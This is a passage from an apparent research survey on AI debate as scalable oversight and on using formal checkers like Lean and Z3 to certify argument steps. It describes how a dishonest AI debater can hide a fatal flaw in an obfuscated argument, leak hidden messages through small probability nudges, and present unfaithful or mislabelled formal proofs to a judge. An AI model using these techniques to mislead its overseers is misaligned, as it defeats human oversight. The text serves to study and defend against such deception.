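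If B can always find the bad step, a checker saves the judge little work. The judge examines only one step with or without the checker, which helps only if that step is mechanical. The checker is much more useful when B cannot find the bad step.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

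A simple illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors smaller than itself, picks a number *X*, and argues that there are none below *X* and none above it. The honest debater can show with a standard test that the number is not prime, so at least one of the two claims must be false. Working out which one would amount to factoring the number, which may be far beyond either debater. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the ranges, almost every range that the judge could check contains no factor.

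Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. A formal checker would settle the case more directly. The honest debater could produce a machine-checkable proof that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater could not prove its claim about every range, because at least one of those claims is false.

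The physics arguments are harder to deal with because their steps are in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano describe how to build them. The debater starts from the answer to be defended and looks for a related sub-claim that would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way, without ever needing to know whether it is false. After many repetitions, either the current sub-claim happens to be true or the debater has made so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

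An honest argument can look to the judge just like a dishonest one with a hidden flaw. It may be long and need every one of its steps, while a dishonest opponent insists that it contains an error but can't say where. A step the judge checks at random will always be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can only trust arguments that are small enough for random checks to expose a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws.

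A checker helps by reducing the number of steps where a flaw could be. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an argument depends on all 1,000 of its steps and exactly one is false, but neither debater can locate it. The judge examines steps at random, without repeats, and always recognizes the false one on seeing it. A checker working from faithful formalizations certifies 960 of the steps and never certifies a false one. The false step must then be among the 40 left to human judgement.

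| | No checker | 960 steps certified |
|---|---|---|
| Steps where the flaw could be | 1,000 | 40 |
| Chance that one random check finds it | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Checks needed for an even chance of finding it | 500 | 20 |
| Checks needed to examine every uncertified step | 1,000 | 40 |

A single check would still miss the flaw 39 times out of 40. The last row probably matters more, because a judge might be willing to examine 40 steps but not 1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove the same relationship for a person reviewing one AI's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must satisfy *J* requirements, checking one at random exposes a conflict, if there is one, with probability at least 1/*J*. Certifying some of the requirements reduces *J*.

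The certified percentage can mislead, because what counts is the number of uncertified steps. A debater could add 9,000 trivial steps to the argument, have the checker certify them all, and describe the result as 99.6% verified. The judge would still have 40 steps to examine, with the same odds on each check as before.

The assumption that the formalizations are faithful is the weakest one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw is in a certified step because the translation into logic was wrong, as when one symbol covered two meanings of "safe". Checking one of the 40 remaining steps at random would then find the flaw 2.25% of the time, down from 2.5%. But the judge could check all 40 and still miss the flaw 10% of the time, while believing that the whole argument had been covered.

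### Arguments that can survive a mistake

Theorists have mostly addressed obfuscation differently, by requiring arguments that still hold if a few steps are wrong.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is instead of having to find the false one. Alice picks a sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and states whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction right and loses in the same proportion if she has it wrong.

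Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. Alice picks one at random and says Bob's figure is too low, and a person then judges the sub-claim. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average, she gains nothing from a flaw she cannot locate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing power not too far above Alice's, can always find probabilities that she can't tell apart from the truth, on average over the questions. Their bound on Bob's computing includes the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. For ten sub-claims that factor is about a billion, so the protocol is practical only if Alice splits each claim into very few parts.

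An honest Alice also has a harder time than before, because Bob can beat a long argument by slightly doubting every step. If an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps, the conclusion can be certainly false even if each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, since exactly one step may be wrong and each may be equally likely to be that one. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore requires the argument to be stable. A split into sub-claims is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong.

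Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that works according to two-thirds of the published studies. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most 4%, so *ρ* is 4. When an honest prover has no stable argument, the protocol may reject a true claim, so it needs stability to be useful. Its safety doesn't depend on stability, because a dishonest prover gains nothing by making an unstable argument.

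This does not fit formal proof very well. A deductive argument normally needs every one of its premises, so with 40 uncertain premises *ρ* is 40. Certification removes the other 960 steps from the count, but the conclusion still depends just as much on each remaining premise. To reduce that dependence, a debater would need several independent reasons for believing each premise, and those reasons will often rest on evidence that a checker can't assess.

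In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover and estimator, which they describe as the first such test. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset. Stronger models stood in for the human judge at the end of each debate. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give probabilities that matched the stronger models' verdicts, and trained the prover by reinforcement learning. The training did not work. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, while the prover barely changed from its starting point and received mostly negative rewards. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims drifted away from the original claim and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

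Guan and Hou say that this does not refute the protocol, but they call the failures structural rather than a result of small scale. Their evidence hardly supports that. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, the debates were shallow, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained for only 120 iterations. They never tested obfuscated arguments, because the models failed to learn even the ordinary game. The experiment mainly shows that small models that can't break a claim into sensible parts won't learn to do so from this reward.

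Theory also gives a reason to expect trouble with training. The average payoff the theorem guarantees an honest prover shrinks quickly as debates get deeper. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels below the opening claim, the guarantee is 1/4,096, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. A training process could easily lose such a small signal in the noise. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should make learning central to any account of scalable oversight, and results like these support that.

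*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that is simpler to play. After Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, Bob can either show that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or choose a sub-claim to pursue. Suppose that Alice cites 99 papers and the claim stands if a majority of them support it. If she says that 50 do, a single mistake would remove the majority, and Bob can object. If she says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of those 66 do not support it. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of catching a lie.

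The same calculation applies at every level. With three levels of 99 sub-claims each, the full tree has about 970,000 endpoints, but Bob follows a lie all the way to the bottom with probability at least 1/64. Repeating the debate makes detection nearly certain. For every individual question, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas prover-estimator debate protects against a dishonest prover only on average. That should make training easier, though Li and colleagues have proved theorems but have not trained any models.

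They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. With *d* levels, finding the flaw takes on the order of *ρ*ᵈ queries. A formal checker could reduce this number without contradicting the theorem, because a step it can certify doesn't require a judgement query, so certification could lower *ρ* for a particular argument.

### Doing without the opponent

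All of these protocols need two debaters of roughly equal ability, at least one of whom must have a reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues remove the second debater when the computation has some extra structure.

In the first case, the result stays the same even if a small fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers change. The prover lists every question put to the oracle during the computation, with its answer, and sends the verifier a checksum that makes the list hard to alter later. The prover then proves mathematically that the claimed result follows from a list very close to this one, and the verifier checks a few of the listed questions with the oracle directly. In the most efficient version, the verifier asks on the order of 1/*ε* questions, or about a hundred if the result holds despite errors in 1% of the answers.

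Chen and colleagues consider this assumption natural. People make mistakes, so a result that flips when a few of their answers change means little. Developers could also make a computation more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This deals with random errors, but it does not help if everyone shares a misconception, and it does not make a deductive argument less dependent on a premise that everyone agrees is doubtful.

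In the second case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, whose mathematical structure means the verifier needs only one query. Chen and colleagues suggest encoding a database such as the web in this form. Human judgement seems unlikely to have a comparable structure.

The single-prover protocols divide the work between mathematics and people much as a debate with a formal checker would. A mathematical proof covers the deterministic part of the computation, and random questions cover the part that relies on judgement. However, someone has to write out the entire computation as an explicit circuit before the protocol starts. That is reasonable for a database search but would be much harder for an argument about whether to license a pump.

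### Honest debates that mislead

The theorems so far concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider what else the judge might take away from a debate. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause. The verdict is right and every statement is accurate, but the judge has also formed a view on a question that nobody debated.

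They analyse this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where A states a probability at each step. A nudges every probability up or down, depending on the hidden message. If the nudges are small enough, B can't successfully object to any of them and A wins about as often as before. The leaked information grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the nudge size, until the message is fully revealed. Holland and colleagues propose letting B also object to a consistent drift over many rounds. This catches smaller nudges but requires more work from the verifier.

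A formal checker would close this channel for the steps it certifies, since those steps have no probability to nudge. A debater could still choose which true statements to prove. In the bridge debate, every calculation about corroded steel could pass the checker and the judge would still blame the maintenance crew.

### Verifying the protocol itself

Researchers can also use formal tools to verify the rules of a debate rather than the arguments made in it. The main example is *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a Lean proof of the central theorem about the version with random human answers. It shows that an honest A who is right wins with probability at least 3/5, and that a dishonest A who is wrong wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest B. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. The Lean version measures time only by counting oracle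 queries, and it leaves out the protocol's memory use. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the purpose was mainly to learn Lean, but where the constants differ, the formal ones should be trusted.

The Lean proof shows that the theorem follows from its definitions, but it does not check any step of an actual debate. One of those definitions treats a person's answers as independent random draws from a black box, and whether people behave that way is an empirical question. This kind of verification can still catch mathematical errors. An earlier preprint on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of the wrong sort of probability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error. Trying to prove the theorem in Lean would probably have exposed it, because the kernel would have rejected a proof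 that didn't work with the stated definition.

Jha, Belardinelli and Toni (2019), in *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory*, represent a debate as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. A program called a model checker explores the possible sequences of moves and determines whether the side defending the first argument has a winning strategy. The general-purpose model checker they used reached the half-hour time limit with 80 arguments and many attacks between them, and it ran out of memory at ten arguments under a more demanding definition of winning. Solvers built for such problems took less than a hundredth of a second, so speed is not the main obstacle.

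A bigger limitation for AI debate is that the method treats each argument as a unit with no internal structure. In the pump debate, those units would be A's case, B's objection and A's bridging premise. If B had no further objection, the model checker would find that A wins, whether or not the bridging premise is true.

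## What a formal check certifies in ordinary-language argument

A formal checker works only with the formal text it receives. From such a text, a debater can obtain four kinds of certificate.

| Certificate | How a checker produces it | Use in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion follows | Lean accepts a proof, or Z3 finds that the premises and the negated conclusion cannot all be true | The opponent has to attack a premise or the translation instead of the inference |
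| The premises are consistent | Z3 finds an interpretation that makes all of them true | A debater can answer the charge of self-contradiction |
| A counterexample exists | Z3 finds an interpretation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false | The opponent can show the judge exactly how the inference fails |
| Certain premises are enough | Z3 returns a subset of the premises that already rules out the negated conclusion | The judge can ignore the other premises |

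A subset of the premises that is enough to prove the conclusion may still include premises that aren't needed. To show that a premise is needed, a debater has to remove it and find a case where the remaining premises are true and the conclusion is false.

Researchers have already run such checks on philosophical arguments. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) reports that the theorem prover Leo-II found a contradiction among the premises of Kurt Gödel's unedited argument for the existence of God. Dana Scott had made a small change while transcribing the argument, and Scott's version is consistent. A debater who found such a contradiction in an opponent's premises would win the point without having to say which premise was false.

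### A philosophical dispute in Lean

Nakamura (2026), in *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4*, addressed a dispute over Spinoza's argument that no two substances, meaning things that exist in their own right, can share an attribute such as thought or extension. Jonathan Bennett objected in 1984 that the argument shows at most that two substances cannot share *all* their attributes. Michael Della Rocca replied in 2008 that Spinoza's full conclusion follows from the principle of sufficient reason, by which every fact has an explanation. If two substances are distinct, something must explain the distinction, and only a difference in attributes could.

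Nakamura wrote this in Lean as the premise that any two distinct substances differ in at least one attribute. Lean accepted a six-line proof that substances with all the same attributes are identical. But it does not follow that substances sharing a single attribute are identical. The core of the counter-model is two substances and two attributes:

| | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Substance 1 | has it | has it |
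| Substance 2 | has it | lacks it |

The substances differ in one attribute, as the premise requires, but share the other. In a debate about Spinoza, this case would settle the dispute over one version of the inference, and Della Rocca's side would need a stronger premise.

Nakamura also tested which premises a conclusion needs. Spinoza's system relies on the claim that God has every attribute that any substance has. This follows from the premises that some god has each such attribute and that there is only one god. Without the second premise, the inference has a three-element counter-model.

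A debater could easily fail to mention how narrow these results are. The first counter-model satisfies Della Rocca's premise but not all of Spinoza's stated axioms. Nakamura expects that a richer model would satisfy them, but has not built one. Stronger versions of the principle of sufficient reason also remain possible. The obvious formalization of the strongest version is that any two distinct things differ in some property. But Lean can prove this without any premises, because only the first thing has the property of being identical to the first thing.

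### False and contradictory premises

Lean accepts this argument about arsenic:

```
example (Thing : Type) (Natural Harmless : Thing → Prop) (arsenic : Thing)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Natural x → Harmless x)
    (h2 : Natural arsenic) : Harmless arsenic :=
  h1 arsenic h2
```

The premise `h1`, that everything natural is harmless, is false, so the argument is valid but not sound.

Contradictory premises are worse because they prove every conclusion. Suppose a debater has both *P* and not-*P* as premises, and let *Q* be any claim at all. From *P* it follows that *P* or *Q* is true. Since not-*P* rules out *P*, *Q* must be true. A solver reaches the same result more directly, because premises that cannot all be true together cannot be true alongside any negated conclusion either. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) illustrates the problem with the hypotheses *n* = 0 and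 *n* = 1. With those two, Lean will prove false arithmetic:

```
example (n : Nat) (h0 : n = 0) (h1 : n = 1) : 2 + 2 = 5 := by omega
```

A proof that relies only on contradictory premises is vacuous. In practice, the contradiction can be hard to spot. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a competition problem about an infinite periodic sequence of letters whose smallest period is *N*. When the translators formalized the condition that *N* is the smallest period, they mistakenly let zero count as a period. Every sequence stays the same when shifted by zero places, so no sequence could satisfy the hypotheses, and a model proved the theorem from the contradiction without any bug in Lean.

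Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found a subtler case in a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The reference work lists the zeros in order of absolute value. The Lean version assumed a complete list in order of their real parts, and no such list exists. Every AI judge they tried called the translation faithful, and the proof compiled. They caught the error by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and running the proof again. It still compiled, so the proof did not depend on the conclusion.

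In a debate, the opponent could give a solver the premises without any conclusion. If the result is `unsat`, the premises contradict each other and the certificate is worthless, since a contradiction proves everything in classical logic. This check should be routine, because debaters could contradict themselves without meaning to. Someone might cite one study that puts an effect at 5% and another that puts it at 7%, and enter both figures as facts about the same quantity. The premises should instead be that each study *reports* its figure. A few logicians would object to the rule that contradictions prove everything. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, point out that a classical logician and a paraconsistent one, who rejects this rule, will give incompatible verdicts on contradictory premises.

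### Unfaithful translations

Suppose a debater claims that there are infinitely many odd numbers and offers this as the proof:

```
theorem infinitely_many_odd_numbers :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ m, n ≤ m ∧ Nat.Prime m :=
  Nat.exists_infinite_primes
```

Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem is about primes. The theorem's name has no effect on the check. The example is adapted from one in Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026). *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* uses the original to show that a proof can compile after somebody has changed a word. The intended claim and the proved claim are both true, so looking for false theorems would not expose the mistake.

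Misleading names occur in practice. An early draft of the Spinoza project contained a theorem called `A12_full_NOT_demotable_from_PSR_alone` whose statement was just `True`, which Lean proves trivially. Nakamura removed it after realizing that readers might take it for a machine-checked result, but a debater rewarded for winning would have no reason to remove it.

Donaldson (2026) notes that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, which includes the theorem statement and every definition it uses. The arsenic argument contains no definitions, but a theorem in advanced mathematics may depend on hundreds, and an error in any of them can change the theorem's meaning.

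A formal check can also reject a correct argument. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean and gives feedback on them. Experts separately judged whether each step was correct, whether the system's verdict was accurate, and whether the translation was faithful. The system marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error. A judge who took a failed check as proof of a mistake would have ruled against the students who wrote them.

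### A correct answer to another question

A debater can also translate a claim faithfully when the claim doesn't answer the question. Suppose the question is whether any one doctor at a hospital can treat every patient, and the debater proves that for every patient there is a doctor who can treat them:

- asked: ∃d ∀p Treats(d, p)
- proved: ∀p ∃d Treats(d, p)

If one doctor treats only children and another treats only adults, the proved statement can be true while the answer to the question is no. A judge who sees "doctor", "every patient" and a green tick could easily miss the difference.

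The best-known machine-checked proof of 2026 is a milder case. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean files, states the theorem more exactly. For every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions *and a smooth external force* for which no smooth solution lasts forever. This matches two of the alternatives in the official Millennium Prize problem, so it answers the official question, but it does not establish whether a fluid can blow up with no force acting on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published material narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not.

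The question itself may also contain a mistake. Mei and Douglas checked a benchmark problem that asked for a proof that one constant bounds the error of a certain series at every length. The Lean statement was an accurate translation, and several AI judges approved it. But the claim is false, and the exponential function is a counterexample. A translation shouldn't aim to be faithful when the original text is wrong, though a debater could still use the counterexample.

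### What the argument leaves out

The standard example of a missing consideration is a bird called Tweety. A debater argues that birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and so Tweety flies:

1. ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x))
2. Bird(tweety)
3. Therefore Flies(tweety)

The argument is valid. The opponent then reveals that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly:

4. Penguin(tweety)
5. ∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x))

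Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that extra premises never remove a conclusion. The new facts therefore don't cancel the old conclusion, though one would expect them to. The premises now prove both that Tweety flies and that Tweety doesn't fly. Because they are contradictory, they also prove every other statement, however unrelated to Tweety.

The debater could repair the rule by limiting it to birds that are not penguins, but other exceptions would remain, such as ostriches and birds with broken wings. A general fix is to say that every bird flies unless it is abnormal in some relevant way, and to add the premise that Tweety is not abnormal. The argument is then valid, and the judge can see that it assumes nothing important is missing. The checker cannot confirm that assumption, so the opponent has to find any relevant exception, such as Tweety being a penguin.

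Many everyday arguments are defeasible like this one, meaning they give good reasons that further information could defeat. Logicians have developed several ways to handle such arguments, but each lacks some guarantee that deduction provides.

**Defeasible logics** allow rules with exceptions. In Raymond Reiter's default logic, from 1980, a rule can say that if something is a bird, and nothing known implies that it does not fly, then it flies. The conclusion no longer follows once someone adds that the bird is a penguin, which cannot fly. A certificate therefore holds only for the information supplied, and an opponent can overturn it by adding information, without showing that anything in it was wrong. Rules can also conflict. If Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, the rules support two acceptable sets of conclusions about a Quaker Republican, and the logic alone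 gives no basis for choosing between them. Applying a rule also requires showing that something does *not* follow from what is known, which no procedure can do in general for statements with "for every" and "there is".

**Argumentation frameworks**, the sets of arguments and attacks between them that Jha and colleagues gave to a model checker, go back to a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung. In the most cautious version, one accepts every argument that nobody has attacked, rejects whatever those arguments attack, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats. Suppose "Tweety is a penguin" attacks "Tweety flies", and "the zoo mixed up the labels" attacks "Tweety is a penguin". Nothing attacks the claim about the labels, so it is accepted, the penguin claim is rejected, and "Tweety flies" is accepted. If two arguments attack only each other, the cautious version accepts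 neither. A program can certify the calculation, but acceptance means only that an argument survived the attacks somebody made, not that it is true or valid. Someone also has to decide what counts as an attack.

Graded versions give each argument a score instead. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, used one called QuAD, in which attackers lower a score and supporters raise it. Their debates came without weights, so they gave every argument a starting weight of 0.5. A single attacker with score *s* multiplies its target's weight by 1 − *s*. With equal weights, "Tweety is a penguin" would reduce "Tweety flies" to 0.25, when the score should be zero. The method also doesn't work if attacks form a loop, which they often do when two debaters reply to each other. Sanayei and colleagues also asked four models from 2024 to rank arguments by reading the debate. With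 the best prompting method, the average rank correlation with QuAD was 0.46 on short online debates and 0.35 on scenes from *Twelve Angry Men*, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

**Probabilities** are the most natural way to handle Tweety, because it is consistent to say that perhaps 95% of birds fly and no penguins do. For a valid argument, the chance that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false, so four premises at 95% each guarantee a conclusion at 80% or more. But rules of thumb can no longer be chained together, since all penguins are birds and nearly all birds fly, yet no penguins fly. People also have to supply the numbers and say how the pieces of evidence are related before a checker can verify the arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if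 they were independent.

Giovannelli and Kent built a debate system that combines some of these ideas. Each AI debater gives its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims a strength between 0 and 1, and software prevents any claim from being stronger than its weakest support, which exposes poorly supported claims. However, the system scores a position by multiplying the average strength of its claims by *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of claims. A position resting on one conclusive proof therefore scores 0.5, while a position with four claims of strength 0.7 scores 0.56. This formula may suit the open-ended questions the system is for, but it would be a bad way to reward a debater who had a proof.

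### A checked theorem and an unchecked argument

A Lean proof may not show that a written argument is correct, even in mathematics, where people can often state the question exactly and a proof leaves no room for exceptions. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization. In proof production, someone has already translated the theorem correctly, and an AI uses a written proof to find a formal one. It succeeds when Lean accepts the result with no gaps or extra axioms. In faithful translation, the AI must translate the whole text, including definitions, intermediate results and reasoning, without changing the meaning.

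They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an invalid proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a proof that compiled. The model had proved the statement, which is probably what most users would want. But someone who took the Lean proof as a check of the original argument would have approved an invalid argument.

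Bastounis and colleagues argue that the same gap exists between OpenAI's written Navier-Stokes proof and its Lean files. One example is an estimate for the equation *N*φ = *F*, where *F* is a known periodic function of two variables and φ is the solution. The estimate bounds the size of the solution and its first *m* derivatives by the size of *F* and a larger number of its derivatives:

- written proof: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
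- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean result is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative. In the other example, a bound on a term involving pressure, the written version uses one measure of the difference between two velocity fields, and the Lean version also uses a measure of how steeply that difference varies. The two proofs also differ substantially.

These mismatches do not put the theorem in doubt. Lean has checked it, and Quanta Magazine reported that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean files do not establish that the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong. They are correct, though "mistranslation" is a strong word for some of the mismatches. OpenAI described the files as formalizations of the *results* in its papers, which need not include every intermediate estimate. The written argument for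 the first estimate is also short and looks sound. Solving the equation loses one power of frequency, so four extra derivatives leave a series whose terms shrink as the inverse cube of the frequency, which is fast enough to converge in two dimensions.

A formal proof of the theorem is still some evidence for the written argument, particularly if both follow the same overall plan. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues that mathematicians who report results obtained with language models should supply a formalization, even though it cannot give certainty. Its reason is that a long, novel informal argument is more likely to be wrong and harder to check.

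The kind of autoformalization a debate needs depends on what the judge has to decide. If the whole question has an agreed formal statement, any proof of that statement is enough. But in most debates, the judge reads an argument in ordinary language and sees certificates for some of its steps. A certificate for a different argument from the one the judge read is misleading, even if both arguments reach the same conclusion. It could also harm training. If the software that produces certificates corrects a debater's mistakes without reporting them, the debater earns reward for arguments that were wrong.

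Some researchers are trying to check the written reasoning directly. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) maps each sentence in Euclid's proofs to a step in a formal proof. *FaithSieve* (2026) breaks proofs into small steps and treats a Lean result as evidence only if it concerns the same step as the text and states that step faithfully. This is close to what a verified debate would require, but someone still has to judge whether each formal step matches the written one.

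Some questions about mathematics are not about correctness at all. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau suggests testing debate with the question "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters see the textbook proof and the judge does not. A dishonest debater can present a perfectly correct proof of X that the book doesn't use. Lean would accept it, and the judge would learn nothing about the book. Proving that Y implies X wouldn't help either, because once X is proved, it follows from anything:

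```
example (X Y : Prop) (hX : X) : Y → X := fun _ => hX
```

Formalizing the book's proof and using Lean to list the theorems it depends on could give the wrong answer, because the formal version may omit a step of the original. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a correct proof about symmetric matrices that first changes to a basis in which the matrix is diagonal, and the Lean proof it returned left that step out. Someone who inspected only the Lean version would conclude that the original didn't use diagonalization. A verbatim quotation from the book would be better evidence than any formal proof, but it might not be conclusive if the author used Y without naming it. Pfau chose the question because it requires a sense of which proofs are natural, and says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like.

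### How hard faithful translation can be

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation is. A textbook might fix a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients and define *n* as the smallest natural number for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but *r* refers to a number only if such an *n* exists. If it doesn't, they argue, a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark.

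They prove that when *k* is at least nine, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether *n* exists. The proof builds on an older result that, for any program, there is a polynomial with nine unknowns for which the equation has a solution at *n* exactly when the program halts on input *n*. So *n* exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Deciding this is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program halts on one given input. Even someone who could solve the halting problem would have to try the inputs one by one. They would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever, if there was one, but could never be sure that there was none.

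More complicated definitions give still harder problems, at arbitrarily high finite levels of the standard hierarchy. Bastounis and colleagues therefore call faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem". More exactly, a translator that always returned either a faithful translation or a correct refusal would have to solve problems at every finite level.

One might hope that Lean would reject the bad cases. They show that it won't, with an example that in slightly shortened form looks like this:

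```
def B (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x y : ℕ, (x : ℤ) + y - n ≠ 0
noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | B n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)
theorem identity : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The equation *x* + *y* − *n* = 0 always has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0, so there is no smallest *n* without a solution. But Lean's library defines the least element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. That makes `n₀` equal to 0 and `r` equal to 1, and the theorem passes the check.

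### Contesting a translation

The theorem rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is right about every possible text. A debate needs much less, since its translator only has to handle the texts used in that debate. Z3 is similarly useful even though it sometimes returns "unknown". The theorem also doesn't show how often hard cases come up, and the missing *n* in the example above takes only one line to expose.

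A debater can also leave open whether *n* exists, an option the theorem leaves out, by writing "if such an *n* exists" in front of the claim and listing the existence of *n* as an unproved premise. Bastounis and colleagues might not call this a faithful translation, because the textbook took the existence of *n* for granted. It is arguably better for a debate, though, because the opponent can attack the premise. With *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, the opponent would win the point immediately.

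Most of the mistranslations described above are ordinary slips, such as sorting by the wrong quantity or forgetting to exclude zero. *AIProver* (2026) gives its AI agent a checklist for finding them. The agent goes through the English clause by clause and finds the part of the formal statement that corresponds to each object, hypothesis, quantifier and conclusion. Then it checks the formal statement for anything that has no basis in the English. An opponent in a debate could use the same checklist and show the judge only the clause that fails.

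It probably matters that somebody other than the translator does this. *AI4SLT* (2026), an account of formalizing statistical learning theory, describes three wrong statements that survived several rounds of the AI agent's own review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person built counterexamples showing they were false. Bastounis and colleagues give a larger example. In spring 2026, Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AIs doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Lean users soon objected. Meta's paper had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalized, but a user who went through them could not find one without a fatal error. These critics were experts with a reason to look, and debate tries to create roughly that kind of critic by rewarding the opponent.

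An opponent helps less when the original text is ambiguous. Spinoza wrote that no two substances have the same nature *sive* attribute, and the Latin word can mean either "that is to say" or "or alternatively". Nakamura took it to mean "that is to say". On the other reading, the sentence makes two claims, and the counter-model refutes only the derivation of the one about attributes. Unlike Spinoza, a debater can be made to choose a reading, as A was with "safe" in the pump debate. The judge then has to decide whether that reading still answers the question.

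Long translations are a more serious problem. The opponent can contest a translation only by finding the fault, and a formal argument may rest on thousands of definitions. Bastounis and colleagues found their two Navier-Stokes examples with help from GPT-6 Astra, and describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. A debater could therefore obfuscate the translation, just as it could obfuscate the argument. The opponent would then know that the translation changes the meaning somewhere but be unable to show the judge where.

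## Experiments on debates where the judge can check some claims

A debater who knows that the opponent's argument is wrong still has to convince the judge, who may not be able to tell which of them is right. Several groups have therefore run debates in which the judge can confirm some claims without trusting either side. In some, software searched a text for a quotation, and in others the judge worked through a short example by hand. These checks were much simpler than a proof assistant or a solver, so the experiments don't test formal checkers directly, but they give a fair idea of how judges treat claims they can and can't confirm.

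### Verified quotes

Michael and colleagues used the simplest checker in any debate experiment. In their debates about science fiction stories, software marked verbatim quotations from a story the judge could not see. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and a typical debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Even so, judges were right 84% of the time, not far below the highest achievable accuracy, which Michael and colleagues put at about 92.5% because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer.

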